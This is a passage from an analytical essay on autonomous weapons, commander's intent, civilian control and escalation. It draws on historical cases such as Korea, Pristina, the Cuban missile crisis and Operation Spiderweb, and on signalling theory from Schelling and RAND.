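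Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy who studied under Huntington, calls this the "normal" theory and thinks the best wartime leaders broke it. His book *Supreme Command* (2002) follows Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who questioned their generals about everything. In PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command*, Cohen describes how Churchill responded to an exercise of January 1941 in which a simulated German invasion of Britain went alarmingly well. Churchill asked how many ships the planners had given the Germans and where the invaders got their fuel, because his cabinet was about to decide whether it could spare tanks for North Africa. He also had to decide whether British bombers should drop chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The bomber chiefs wanted it to protect their crews, but the air defence chiefs feared the Germans would copy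 it over British cities.

Cohen chose four exceptional men who won, so his cases cannot show that probing usually helps. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books objected that whether a decision is correct matters more than whether the person who makes it wears a uniform. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, studied President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq, which Bush's main commanders opposed. He found that the case supported neither deferring to commanders nor simply overriding them. Deferring would have meant no extra troops, while simply overriding them might have provoked a revolt among the generals and lost Bush his support at home.

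Autonomous weapons make Huntington's bargain harder to keep, because he gave officers freedom on the strength of their professional judgement, and a patrol boat's software has none. Cohen's leaders, by contrast, would question the five-mile line much as Churchill asked about fuel. They would ask why it is five miles, what happens to a boat that is going home, and whether anyone can recall the patrol. The political scientist Risa Brooks expects such questions to become harder to ask. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, she writes that civilians will need technical training to challenge what officers tell them about AI. She also imagines the commander of a naval strike group simply telling a machine to "protect the carrier". That order would bypass the subordinate commanders who now coordinate the defence, and so remove several people who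 might have asked about an exception.

### What a subordinate can add to an order

In June 1999, as NATO troops moved into Kosovo after the air war against Yugoslavia, a small Russian force reached the airport at Pristina first. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered the British general on the ground, Mike Jackson, to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. Jackson refused, telling Clark that he was not going to start a third world war for him, and took the matter to London, which backed him. The Russians later joined the peacekeeping force. Clark's order had a clear military purpose, but Jackson also considered what the alliance wanted from the whole operation and what it would not risk, which the order did not cover.

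People are unreliable at judging whether an order still serves its political purpose. In Korea, the American officers who marched to the Yalu mostly did as MacArthur told them, and a lieutenant with a poor grasp of alliance politics may do more harm by guessing than by obeying. The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that people can sometimes notice when an order no longer serves its purpose, and can then stop and ask.

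The fourth premise holds for the weapons that armed forces now use, which have only their settings to work from. It does not cover machines that are given more information. Whether software that can read and reason about political aims could overcome this limitation is a separate and harder question.

### Shirking and incomplete instructions

MacArthur and the patrol boats both defeated their government's purpose, but in different ways. Feaver's best-known theory treats the civilian government as a principal and the armed forces as its agent, terms economists use for someone who hires and someone who is hired. Both may want the country to be safe but disagree about the means, and the agent knows more about what it is doing. An agent works if it diligently and skilfully does what the principal asked, in the way the principal asked, and leaves the principal's decisions to the principal. An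 agent that follows its own preferences instead is shirking. Shirking need not involve open defiance. Blankshain quotes the historian Richard Kohn, who observes that officers can slant their advice, leak to the press, or carry out a decision in a way that defeats its intent. Feaver's remedy is for civilians to monitor the armed forces and punish misbehaviour, as Truman eventually did.

The patrol boats had no preferences of their own, and they applied their instructions to a case the instructions did not cover, a boat going home under a secret agreement. Lawyers rarely need to worry about agents of this kind. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard American statement of agency law, which says that a principal's control is always incomplete because no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". The statement treats an agent's independence as the source of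 the risk. The risk in the strait came from perfect execution of incomplete instructions, and a human captain's independence would have reduced it.

Monitoring and punishment do not help here, because the patrol boats' logs would show a warning, an armed boat inside the line and a shot in accordance with the settings. In CERL's *Magnifying human confusion*, Heather Roff, who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, points to an American military distinction between positive control, the assurance that forces carry out authoritative instructions, and negative control, the prevention of unauthorised use. The admiral had both, but lacked a way to learn that the government no longer wanted an authorised use of force and to pass that on to the boats in time.

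Commanders can still shirk when machines do the fighting, because people still choose the settings. A commander who thinks the government is timid can draw a larger area or lower the confidence level the weapon needs to attack, and the weapon will apply those settings as exactly as any others. Brooks expects civilian leaders to suspect officers of hiding behind the technology in this way.

### Putting the politics into the intent

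Defenders of commander's intent can reply that the admiral wrote a bad statement of intent. A better one would have said that the neighbour's ally must be kept out of the war, and that escorts should spare boats that have given up the fight.

Sometimes this reply is enough. Hepworth and colleagues work through the example of an autonomous ground vehicle that fetches a wounded soldier. The commander states the purpose and sets bounds on the risk, and the vehicle does the rest. A government is unlikely to change its mind during the drive about rescuing its own wounded. The same holds for a ship's gun that fires at an incoming missile. Both missions are short, and hardly anyone could misread their political purpose.

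Better wording of the commander's intent helps less when a weapon hunts for hours or days. Orders written on Monday cannot include an agreement that leaders reach on Wednesday, and leaders who are negotiating in secret may not want it in anyone's orders. The wording must also be turned into settings, which reduce "avoid provoking the neighbour" to a distance or a heading. Clausewitz, in the old translation on Bibliomania, compares political leaders who order the wrong military measures to someone who speaks a foreign language badly and says what they do not mean. An autonomous patrol boat that is out of contact cannot ask what its orders were meant to say, so it acts on them as written.

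### Machines that keep to the limits

MacArthur's conduct supports a second reply, that machines may stay within political limits better than people do. An autonomous vehicle whose software kept it out of the border provinces would have stopped short of the Yalu whatever its commander thought of the policy. It would have had no ambition, anger about its losses, or confidence that it knew better than the president.

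Software can reliably enforce limits defined by place or time, which is a good reason to build some political limits into it. But this depends on who can change the settings. MacArthur lifted the restriction on American troops himself, and a general with the same powers over a vehicle's software could have redrawn its boundary the same day. Reliability is also harmful when the limit is wrong. If a line in the strait no longer serves the government's purpose, some human captains may still judge the situation correctly, but every patrol boat with the same settings will make the same mistake.

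### Reckless and unlawful reasons

A government's reasons may be foolish, selfish or criminal, as Clausewitz knew. Nielsen quotes his remark that policy may "subserve the ambitions, private interests, and vanity of those in power". Clausewitz set this problem aside because he was writing about the conduct of war, not the quality of governments. Anyone who ranks political purpose above commander's intent has to deal with it, because a weapon that responded perfectly to an aggressor's aims would be under excellent political control and would still make the world worse.

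A weapon can track reasons that are wrong, as in the case of the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack. Tracking identifies whose decision the weapon is carrying out, which helps assign blame, but it gives no reason to approve of the decision. The first premise is limited in the same way. A use of force cannot be justified without a political purpose, but having one does not make the force just. The purpose must be lawful, and the fighting must comply with the law of armed conflict whatever the purpose. Political purpose outranks commander's intent only within those bounds.

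Foolish orders and unlawful ones therefore call for different responses. Officers should argue against a lawful but unwise policy and then carry it out, leaving voters and legislators to punish the leaders who made it. Officers who cannot bear to carry it out can leave. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the American constitution does not require military leaders to stay silent about poor plans or to remain in uniform when they think an order unwise. Soldiers must refuse a plainly criminal order, and since the Nuremberg trials "I was following orders" has been no defence to such crimes. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, an American helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and the villagers they were killing, and told his crew to open fire on the soldiers if they attacked again.

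Nobody in Thompson's position would be present at an attack by autonomous weapons. The engineers and launch crews could still refuse, but only beforehand, knowing the area and class of target without seeing who was there. Engineers can build in some refusals, such as rejecting a hospital's coordinates, but they cannot so easily build in the possibility that a leader's own forces will find an order shameful and stop cooperating. That possibility is an old, informal check on governments. It is weak, since most soldiers obey, but a leader who needs thousands of people to carry out a crime has to worry about it more than one who needs a few dozen.

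An officer who is able to refuse orders is also able to shirk. MacArthur and Jackson each believed he was saving his country, MacArthur from a bad policy and Jackson from a bad order. But Jackson handed the decision back to a government entitled to make it, while MacArthur tried to take a decision away from a government that was entitled to make it. A weapon that held fire in doubtful cases and requested instructions would copy the useful part of Jackson's conduct, provided it could recognise those cases and still reach someone.

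### Who answers for a policy failure

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks who is accountable when an AI system causes an escalation. International law has a good answer only if the system also causes a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Miller proposes to define meaningful human control as whatever control commanders need to meet that duty, including the power to limit where and when a weapon operates. He adds that the doctrine also covers senior civilian leaders. But sinking an armed boat that the rules of engagement have declared hostile is normally not a crime, even if it wrecks a peace agreement, so the doctrine would not make anyone liable for the sinking in the strait.

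Responsibility for the failure is instead political and professional. The ministers made a secret agreement while armed machines were at sea, and they answer to parliament and the voters for not finding out whether anyone could recall the machines. The admiral owed the ministers advice on what the weapons could and could not do, and answers to them if they never heard that the boats would sink anything armed inside the line. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) takes its motto from the American admiral Hyman Rickover, who told Congress in 1961 that a person can delegate responsibility and still have it. That applies to both the ministers and the admiral.

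*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that suppliers' systems may in practice set the boundaries of a military operation while the state remains legally accountable for it. If a manufacturer's default setting determines what counts as an armed boat, ministers may have to answer for a choice they didn't know had been made. They could still have asked about the default before buying the weapon, so buying it without asking was the government's own choice.

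When so many people share the blame, it can happen that no one is held responsible. Miller's treatment of accidents suggests a way to limit this. A commander may not be liable the first time a weapon does something truly unforeseeable, but has a duty to find out why it happened and cannot call it unforeseeable if it happens again. The same rule would suit failures of policy. If a sinking wrecked an agreement, the ministers and the admiral would have to establish which instruction had been missing, and neither could claim that a second such sinking was unforeseeable.

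## Restraint and the thresholds of escalation

If the sinking in the strait brings the neighbour's ally into the war, it does far more damage than the loss of one agreement. Whether that happens depends on how the neighbour and the ally interpret the sinking. Strategists study such reactions as part of escalation. After a 2004 US Air Force war game escalated out of control, surprising even the people running it, the Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation, to study the problem. RAND's report, *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), explains that a conflict can cross a threshold through a change in the weapons and targets, the area of the fighting, or the two sides' demands.

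### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND sorts escalation by how it comes about, because each kind needs a different remedy.

| Kind | Definition | Example in the strait | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A government knowingly crosses a threshold | Ministers order the bombing of the neighbour's ports | Deterrence, which means convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained |
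| Inadvertent | Someone acts on purpose but does not expect the adversary to see the act as escalatory | Drones sink boats that are going home, as their settings require | Learning where the adversary's thresholds lie and explaining one's own |
| Accidental | Nobody in authority intended the act | A navigation fault takes a drone into a port, where it hits a ferry | Reliable equipment, training, clear rules and discipline |

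A weapon that malfunctions can cause accidental escalation. The best-known wartime case of such escalation began on 24 August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night, which helped to bring about the Blitz. Engineers can make malfunctions rarer but cannot rule them out. After a malfunction, a government can truthfully tell the other side that the weapon failed and offer the wreckage or software logs as evidence.

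A weapon that does exactly what its commander intended is harder to deal with than one that malfunctions. The admiral meant to sink armed boats and did not expect the neighbour to treat the sinking as a betrayal, so the escalation was inadvertent. Testing would not have prevented it, because tests can show whether a drone hits the right boats but not how a foreign cabinet will react. The government also could not blame a malfunction afterwards, and would have to say that it had meant to sink boats of this kind, but not on that day.

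RAND also counts a deliberate act as accidental if forces commit it because they do not know what their leaders want. The sinking fits that description too if judged by the ministers' intentions rather than the admiral's. The label affects the remedy. If the only problem was that the admiral had not heard about the agreement, better communication would solve it. But sometimes the ministers themselves do not know what the adversary will regard as a grave step. Even a weapon that tracked their reasons perfectly would then escalate the war with their full approval, because those reasons would reflect their ignorance.

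Wars seldom begin by accident. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (MIT Center for International Studies) finds few wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, know of no accidental war. Even in 1940, Churchill chose to bomb Berlin and Hitler chose to bomb London in return. An unintended attack by an autonomous weapon would likewise give leaders a reason to escalate without forcing them to. The danger is greater in a limited war already under way, where each side watches for signs that the other has dropped its restraints.

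### Why a sensor cannot detect a threshold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate openly can still limit a war by settling on limits both recognise without discussion, such as a river, a border, or using no poison gas at all rather than a little. As with the rule about which side of the road to drive on, each side keeps to the limit because it expects the other to do so. A sensor can detect a river, but the river is a limit only because both governments treat it as one.

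The amount of damage an attack causes is not a reliable guide to whether it crosses a threshold of escalation. RAND considers the American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 more destructive than any later air attack, including the atomic bombing of Hiroshima that August. Yet leaders in both Washington and Tokyo saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. An instrument that measured only damage would have ranked the Tokyo raid as the greater escalation.

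The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder. The version in *On Escalation* (1965) has 44 rungs, more than half of which involve nuclear weapons. The image is useful, but it suggests that both sides see the same rungs in the same order. RAND doubts that there is a general answer to whether the first bombing of a city is a bigger step than the first gas attack on soldiers. It also points out that governments can escalate by accident, whereas nobody climbs a ladder by accident. It prefers the image of climbers descending a treacherous mountainside, where a slip can carry them to the bottom.

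Richard Smoke, another American strategist, defined escalation in the 1970s as the crossing of "salient" limits. The Forge, an Australian military journal, summarises these limits as discrete, objective, and understood and respected by both sides. RAND holds that thresholds exist only in the minds of the participants. The two views are compatible if "objective" means that both sides can identify the same physical feature, such as a river. They still differ on whether both sides must know about a threshold for it to count. RAND allows for thresholds that only one side knows about, which the other side can cross without realising it.

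Historians long assumed that the UN advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, provoked China's entry into the Korean War. Chinese records studied by the political scientist Thomas Christensen suggest that the threshold was instead the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, hundreds of kilometres further south. If so, Washington's restriction on American troops near the Chinese border was set in the wrong place, and autonomous vehicles that obeyed it would have crossed the threshold long before they reached the border.

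The choice of weapon can matter as much as where it is used. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles for the first time in that conflict, against an air-defence site in western Bosnia. They chose the missile because it suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw its use as a major escalation. In the same campaign, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth aircraft, although American commanders saw little political difference between dropping a bomb from an F-117 and dropping the same bomb from an F-16.

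Better intelligence would prevent only some of these surprises, because governments hide their weaknesses and a threshold often lies close to a weakness. Sometimes the threshold does not yet exist, because leaders do not decide how serious an act is until it happens. RAND thought that even American leaders could not say in advance how they would respond to the destruction of US satellites.

Other thresholds are obvious to everyone, such as the first use of nuclear weapons or the invasion of a neutral country. Governments can also announce them, as the United States did in 1991 when it warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons. Engineers can write such limits into a weapon as coordinates or forbidden target types, but thresholds that no one has declared are harder to write in.

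### Ordinary targets with nuclear roles

Air forces usually begin a campaign by attacking the enemy's air defences, as the American-led coalition did in Iraq in 1991. Barry Posen, a political scientist, argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that this could have been disastrous in a war with the Soviet Union. NATO planned to suppress Soviet radars and attack submarines in the Arctic, some of which carried nuclear missiles. As the attacks succeeded, Moscow would have become less able to see a nuclear strike coming and less sure that it could retaliate. It might then have used its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, even though NATO wanted only to win the conventional war.

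Ukraine took a smaller version of this risk in May 2024, when its drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that detects incoming ballistic missiles. Ukrainian officials considered the radar a legitimate target because, they said, Russia used it to track Ukrainian air attacks. An American official told *The Washington Post* that the United States was concerned that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

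A radar-hunting munition like the Harpy could be programmed to ignore early-warning radars, because their signals differ from those of the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, but someone would have to think of adding them to the list of signals to ignore. Command posts may have no such detectable difference, because a bunker that relays orders to tank divisions looks the same if it also relays orders to nuclear forces. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". China's DF-26 missile is an example because its crews can fit it with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

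Strategic bombers are mixed targets too, and Ukraine attacked them on 1 June 2025 in an operation called Spiderweb. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them close to several air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Russia's bombers had been firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities for three years, but they were also part of its nuclear forces. The nuclear doctrine that President Vladimir Putin had approved in November 2024 lists attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

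The choice of target was therefore a political act, and President Volodymyr Zelensky supervised the operation. It took place the day before Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul. Keith Kellogg, President Donald Trump's envoy, warned that attacking a country's nuclear forces raises the risk because the attacker cannot know what the other side will do. Russia answered with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. It had also shown restraint after Ukraine struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022. This suggests that damage to part of the bomber fleet was below Russia's nuclear threshold, though Kyiv could not have been certain beforehand.

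The drones had only limited autonomy. Human pilots controlled them through Russian mobile-phone networks. According to the SBU, when some drones lost their signal, AI software flew them along a planned route and set off the warhead at a target that people had already designated. Software can learn to recognise a Tu-95 bomber by its outline, but a drone sent to destroy any military aircraft on an airfield would attack a Tu-95 as readily as a transport plane. Zelensky had to judge whether hitting a Tu-95 on the eve of negotiations was worthwhile.

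### The quarantine of Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes, but President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop more weapons from arriving. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, noted that a blockade could work "without generating extreme Russian reaction".

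In a story that Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) made famous, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara goes to the Navy's operations room on 24 October 1962, as the blockade of Cuba begins, and asks Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, how he will stop the first ship. Anderson waves a manual at him and tells him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), which draws on the journals of McNamara's military aides, dates the argument to the evening of 23 October, before the blockade took effect. The two men disagreed over whether the Navy should follow its customary procedures, which meant boarding ships that did not cooperate and even attacking them. Anderson and another admiral resented McNamara's questions, but other naval leaders thought them a reasonable exercise of civilian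 control. Manthorpe's *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (2013) traces some of the friction to a separate intelligence room next door.

During the 1962 quarantine of Cuba, Admiral Anderson knew how to stop a ship, but McNamara wanted to know what would follow if the Navy stopped a particular Soviet ship on a particular day. Kennedy feared that a captain who refused inspection could set off a fight. The U.S. Naval Institute's *25 Years After Blink* (1987) records that the president made every decision to board. On the morning of 24 October, American intelligence saw the first signs that Soviet ships were stopping or turning back, and Kennedy ordered the Navy to let them go.

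His later decisions followed no rule that a machine could have applied. Early on 25 October the destroyer *Gearing* intercepted the *Bucharest*, a Soviet tanker still sailing towards Cuba. The Navy followed it but did not board, because the Soviets had backed off elsewhere and Washington did not want to push them. The next day sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, without incident. On 27 October another Soviet ship, the *Grozny*, approached the line, and McNamara told the Navy to stay out of sight and track it by radar. Autonomous ships ordered to stop every Soviet cargo vessel at the line would have enforced the blockade more consistently and boarded the *Bucharest*.

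Political control on this scale still had gaps. On 23 October the Pentagon postponed a satellite launch from Cape Canaveral because the rocket would head towards the Soviet Union at a sensitive moment. The launch went ahead on 27 October, probably the most dangerous day of the crisis. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how historians have moved from early accounts of brilliant management by Kennedy's team to accounts of a dangerous draw that owed much to miscalculation, late compromise and luck.

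### Submarine B-59

The Navy was also hunting Soviet submarines. On 23 October Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks, then agreed with McNamara to allow practice charges, which make a loud noise but are unlikely to damage a submarine. The Navy would drop four or five as a signal to surface. The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow on 24 October, but Soviet submarine commanders later said they had never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

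The Americans did not know that four of the submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo. Their captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. Conditions on board were terrible because the boats were not built for tropical waters. One crewman's diary described rashes, failing equipment and severe weight loss.

On 27 October American destroyers found one of the four submarines, B-59, and dropped practice charges around it. According to the National Security Archive, John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, told a conference in 2002 that he and his men resented being limited to practice charges and stuffed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes to make a stronger charge. The crew broke a political restraint that a machine with the right settings would have kept.

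According to the National Security Archive (2022), the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced that night with empty batteries. Captain Valentin Savitsky climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and met searchlights, aircraft passing 20 or 30 metres overhead, cannon fire and destroyers cutting across his bow. He believed that war had begun, called for an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. In the popular version, Savitsky ordered a nuclear launch earlier, under the depth charges, and Arkhipov saved the world by refusing his consent.

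The evidence for this scene is mostly second-hand. Ryurik Ketov, who gave the fullest description of it, commanded a different submarine, and the surviving B-59 officers who confirmed the order were not on the tower. Arkhipov's only public account, from 1997, confirms the searchlights and the gunfire but leaves out the nuclear torpedo and his own role. He did say that a captain in Savitsky's place could have dived by instinct, and that nobody on board would then have doubted they were at war. Savitsky would have needed two other officers to confirm a launch. He therefore probably gave the order, but it is uncertain how close it came to a launch.

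If he had fired, the escalation would have been inadvertent on the American side, at least with respect to the practice charges. Kennedy and McNamara had authorised them as a safe alternative to force and had tried to warn Moscow about them. They did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon or that its captain had not heard of the signal.

### Weapons that are not afraid

Savitsky nearly fired because he thought he was about to die. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that an autonomous weapon could show more restraint than a person in that position, because it has no need to protect itself and can wait until it is sure. The B-59 incident partly supports this argument. Moscow's instruction allowed a nuclear launch only if an attack had holed the hull, and nothing had. An automatic torpedo following that rule would not have fired. But if one of the destroyers had misjudged its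 distance, rammed the submarine and holed its hull, the same torpedo would have fired without anyone considering whether the collision was an accident.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is stronger evidence for Arkin's argument. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when its crew mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The Forge blames the ship's automated Aegis combat system. The US Navy's own investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A machine that acted on the radar data alone would at least not have made that mistake. Iran's leaders believed that the attack was deliberate, which shows that an honest explanation may achieve little.

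Governments also seem to react less strongly when they lose a machine with no one aboard. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated more mildly after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered air strikes in response, cancelled them less than an hour before they were due, and approved cyberattacks instead.

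The Forge draws the opposite lesson from the same incident, arguing that Iran fired because no American would die. If so, drones make the first shot more likely even as they soften the reply. It also cites an armed Iranian drone that entered Israeli airspace in February 2018. Israel shot the drone down and bombed the Syrian base it had flown from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli fighter, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences in return. Both drones were remotely controlled rather than autonomous, and The Forge only infers the Iranian leaders' motives. Still, the cases give reason to doubt that putting fewer crews at risk will always reduce escalation.

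Designers also have to build restraint into a machine. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) reports war games in which autonomous systems interpreted an adversary's signals less well than people did, and escalated where a person would have hesitated. Sacks attributes this to their programming, which often prioritizes deciding fast and exploiting any opening. A designer could reward patience instead, and Horowitz and colleagues think that well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis. They also warn that automation copes badly with events that can only be understood in a wider context.

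Waiting is least risky when a weapon has only itself to protect. An uncrewed boat on patrol can hold fire until an enemy has fired, at the risk of losing only the boat. The patrol boats in the convoy case are guarding merchant sailors, so every minute they wait puts other people at risk, and somebody in government has to decide how much risk those sailors should bear. Lack of fear does not help when a drone hunting for radars or bombers finds exactly the target it was sent to destroy and the harm lies in what that target means to the other side.

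## Force as a signal to an adversary

When President Kennedy let the *Bucharest* sail on towards Cuba in October 1962, he also showed Moscow that he did not want a fight over a tanker. Strategists call this signalling, which means using or withholding force to communicate one's aims, limits or resolve to an adversary. If an autonomous warship had let the tanker pass, Moscow would have had to work out whether Washington had chosen to let it through or the warship was not programmed to stop tankers.

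### Force as bargaining

Schelling gave the standard account in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army can sometimes take what it wants outright, but more often a government hurts the enemy, or threatens to, until the enemy prefers to settle. Schelling regarded this as bargaining. It depends on damage the government has not yet done, because an enemy with nothing left to lose has no reason to give way. It also requires a promise, because, as Schelling pointed out, "one more step and I shoot" stops people only if they believe the speaker will hold fire when they stop.

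The drones in the strait sank boats that were already going home, so the neighbour's government learned that giving way would not bring the promised safety.

The choice of target also conveys a message. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson answered a reported torpedo attack on two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin by bombing North Vietnamese patrol-boat bases and an oil depot. Schelling admired the reply because it fitted the offence, so Hanoi could see what it was for and where it was likely to end. Historians have since concluded that the United States was responding to an attack that never happened, because sonar and radar operators had misread their instruments on a stormy night. The commander on the scene had cabled his doubts within hours and suggested a full evaluation before the United States acted. An autonomous ship that returned fire on the same readings would have acted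 before he could send that warning, although Washington received it and bombed anyway.

### Costs already paid

Even a government that is bluffing can announce that it is ready to fight, so an adversary learns more when the announcement comes with an expense that a bluffer would refuse, such as the cost of moving a fleet across an ocean. Political scientists call this a sunk-cost signal, because the sender has already spent the money, whatever happens next.

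In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (2019), Sterbenz and Trager model a government as willing to fight if *pv* − *c* > 0, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value it places on the prize, and *c* is its cost of war. The adversary cannot see *v*, so it cannot tell a determined government from a bluffing one.

Some invented numbers show how a costly signal helps. Suppose a war for the strait would cost the government 4, and it would win with probability 0.6. A determined government values the strait at 10, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. A bluffing government values it at 3, so fighting would leave it 2.2 worse off. If the neighbour gives way to every convincing threat, a bluffing government gains by making one. But if a convincing threat requires sending a fleet at a cost of 4, the bluffing government would spend 4 to gain 3, so it doesn't send one. The determined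 government still sends the fleet, because it comes out 6 ahead if the neighbour yields.

If the government sends autonomous boats instead of the fleet, sending them costs only 1. If the neighbour is weak and cannot hit back, the war might cost only 1 too. Even the government that values the strait at 3 would then fight, because 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8, so the neighbour can believe the threat without costly proof. But if the neighbour has missiles and a powerful ally, the war still costs 4. The bluffer can then spend 1 in the hope of gaining 3, and the neighbour can no longer tell from the boats' arrival which government it is dealing with.

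Sterbenz and Trager's main conclusion is that cheap machines make a strong state's threats against a weak one more believable, partly because the state can keep the machines on station for a long time. Against an opponent that can do serious damage, a government still has to spend heavily or put its own people at risk to be believed. The ministers in the strait are in that position because of the neighbour's ally, so the neighbour would learn little from a squadron of drones about how much they care.

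### Commitments that bind

A government can also make a threat believable by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. Leaders do this when they promise in public to defend an ally, since voters may punish them for breaking their word. They can also station troops where an attacker would have to kill them. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have held off the Soviet army. Schelling asked what those few thousand soldiers could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it almost impossible for a president to stay out of the war, which the loss of several thousand drones would not have done.

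An autonomous weapon can commit a government to using force in a way that a garrison cannot. If patrol boats sink any armed craft inside a five-mile limit without asking for approval, the neighbouring state need not wonder whether ministers will lose their nerve, because they have already decided and will not be asked again when an armed boat crosses the line.

This works only if the neighbour knows about the arrangement and believes that the ministers cannot quietly switch it off. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could not have deterred Washington. An officer who worked on it later said that its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders, who could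 wait out a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation was certain.

The neighbour must believe that the ministers cannot intervene, which also conflicts with political control. A working override weakens the threat, but without one the threat will be carried out even if the government has changed its mind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that leaders generally want to keep their freedom to decide on escalation, which is a reason to doubt that many will accept such a bargain for nuclear weapons. This is less reassuring for patrol boats and drones, because governments may adopt automatic fire there to beat jamming or save crews, and so commit themselves without meaning to.

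### Risks left partly to chance

A threat to commit suicide is hard to believe, but Schelling thought such threats could work if the person making them gave up some control. He imagined two climbers roped together. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives in. A driver playing chicken can do something similar by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

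*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether handing the last step to a machine has this effect. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon and kept the decision himself. In another, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

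Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) give the detailed figures in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper. Among 800 British adults, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Of this group, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying him, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other. They also put the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. A follow-up with about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. The automatic threat still seemed more believable, but the effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

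The researchers then tested both versions on 117 members of the British parliament. The politicians estimated the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent whether Putin or the machine would decide, but they were about nine points less willing to defy the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would be an easier excuse for backing down.

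These results suggest that delegation can strengthen a threat somewhat, though less clearly among politicians than among the public. The scenario also removed the hardest practical problem, which is proving that the system is switched on, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. The neighbour in the strait would have only the ministers' word that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether a similar advantage exists for conventional weapons, where the threatened damage is far smaller.

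### When nobody is on board

Putting a crew at risk makes a signal stronger, so the loss of an uncrewed system should be easier to overlook. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

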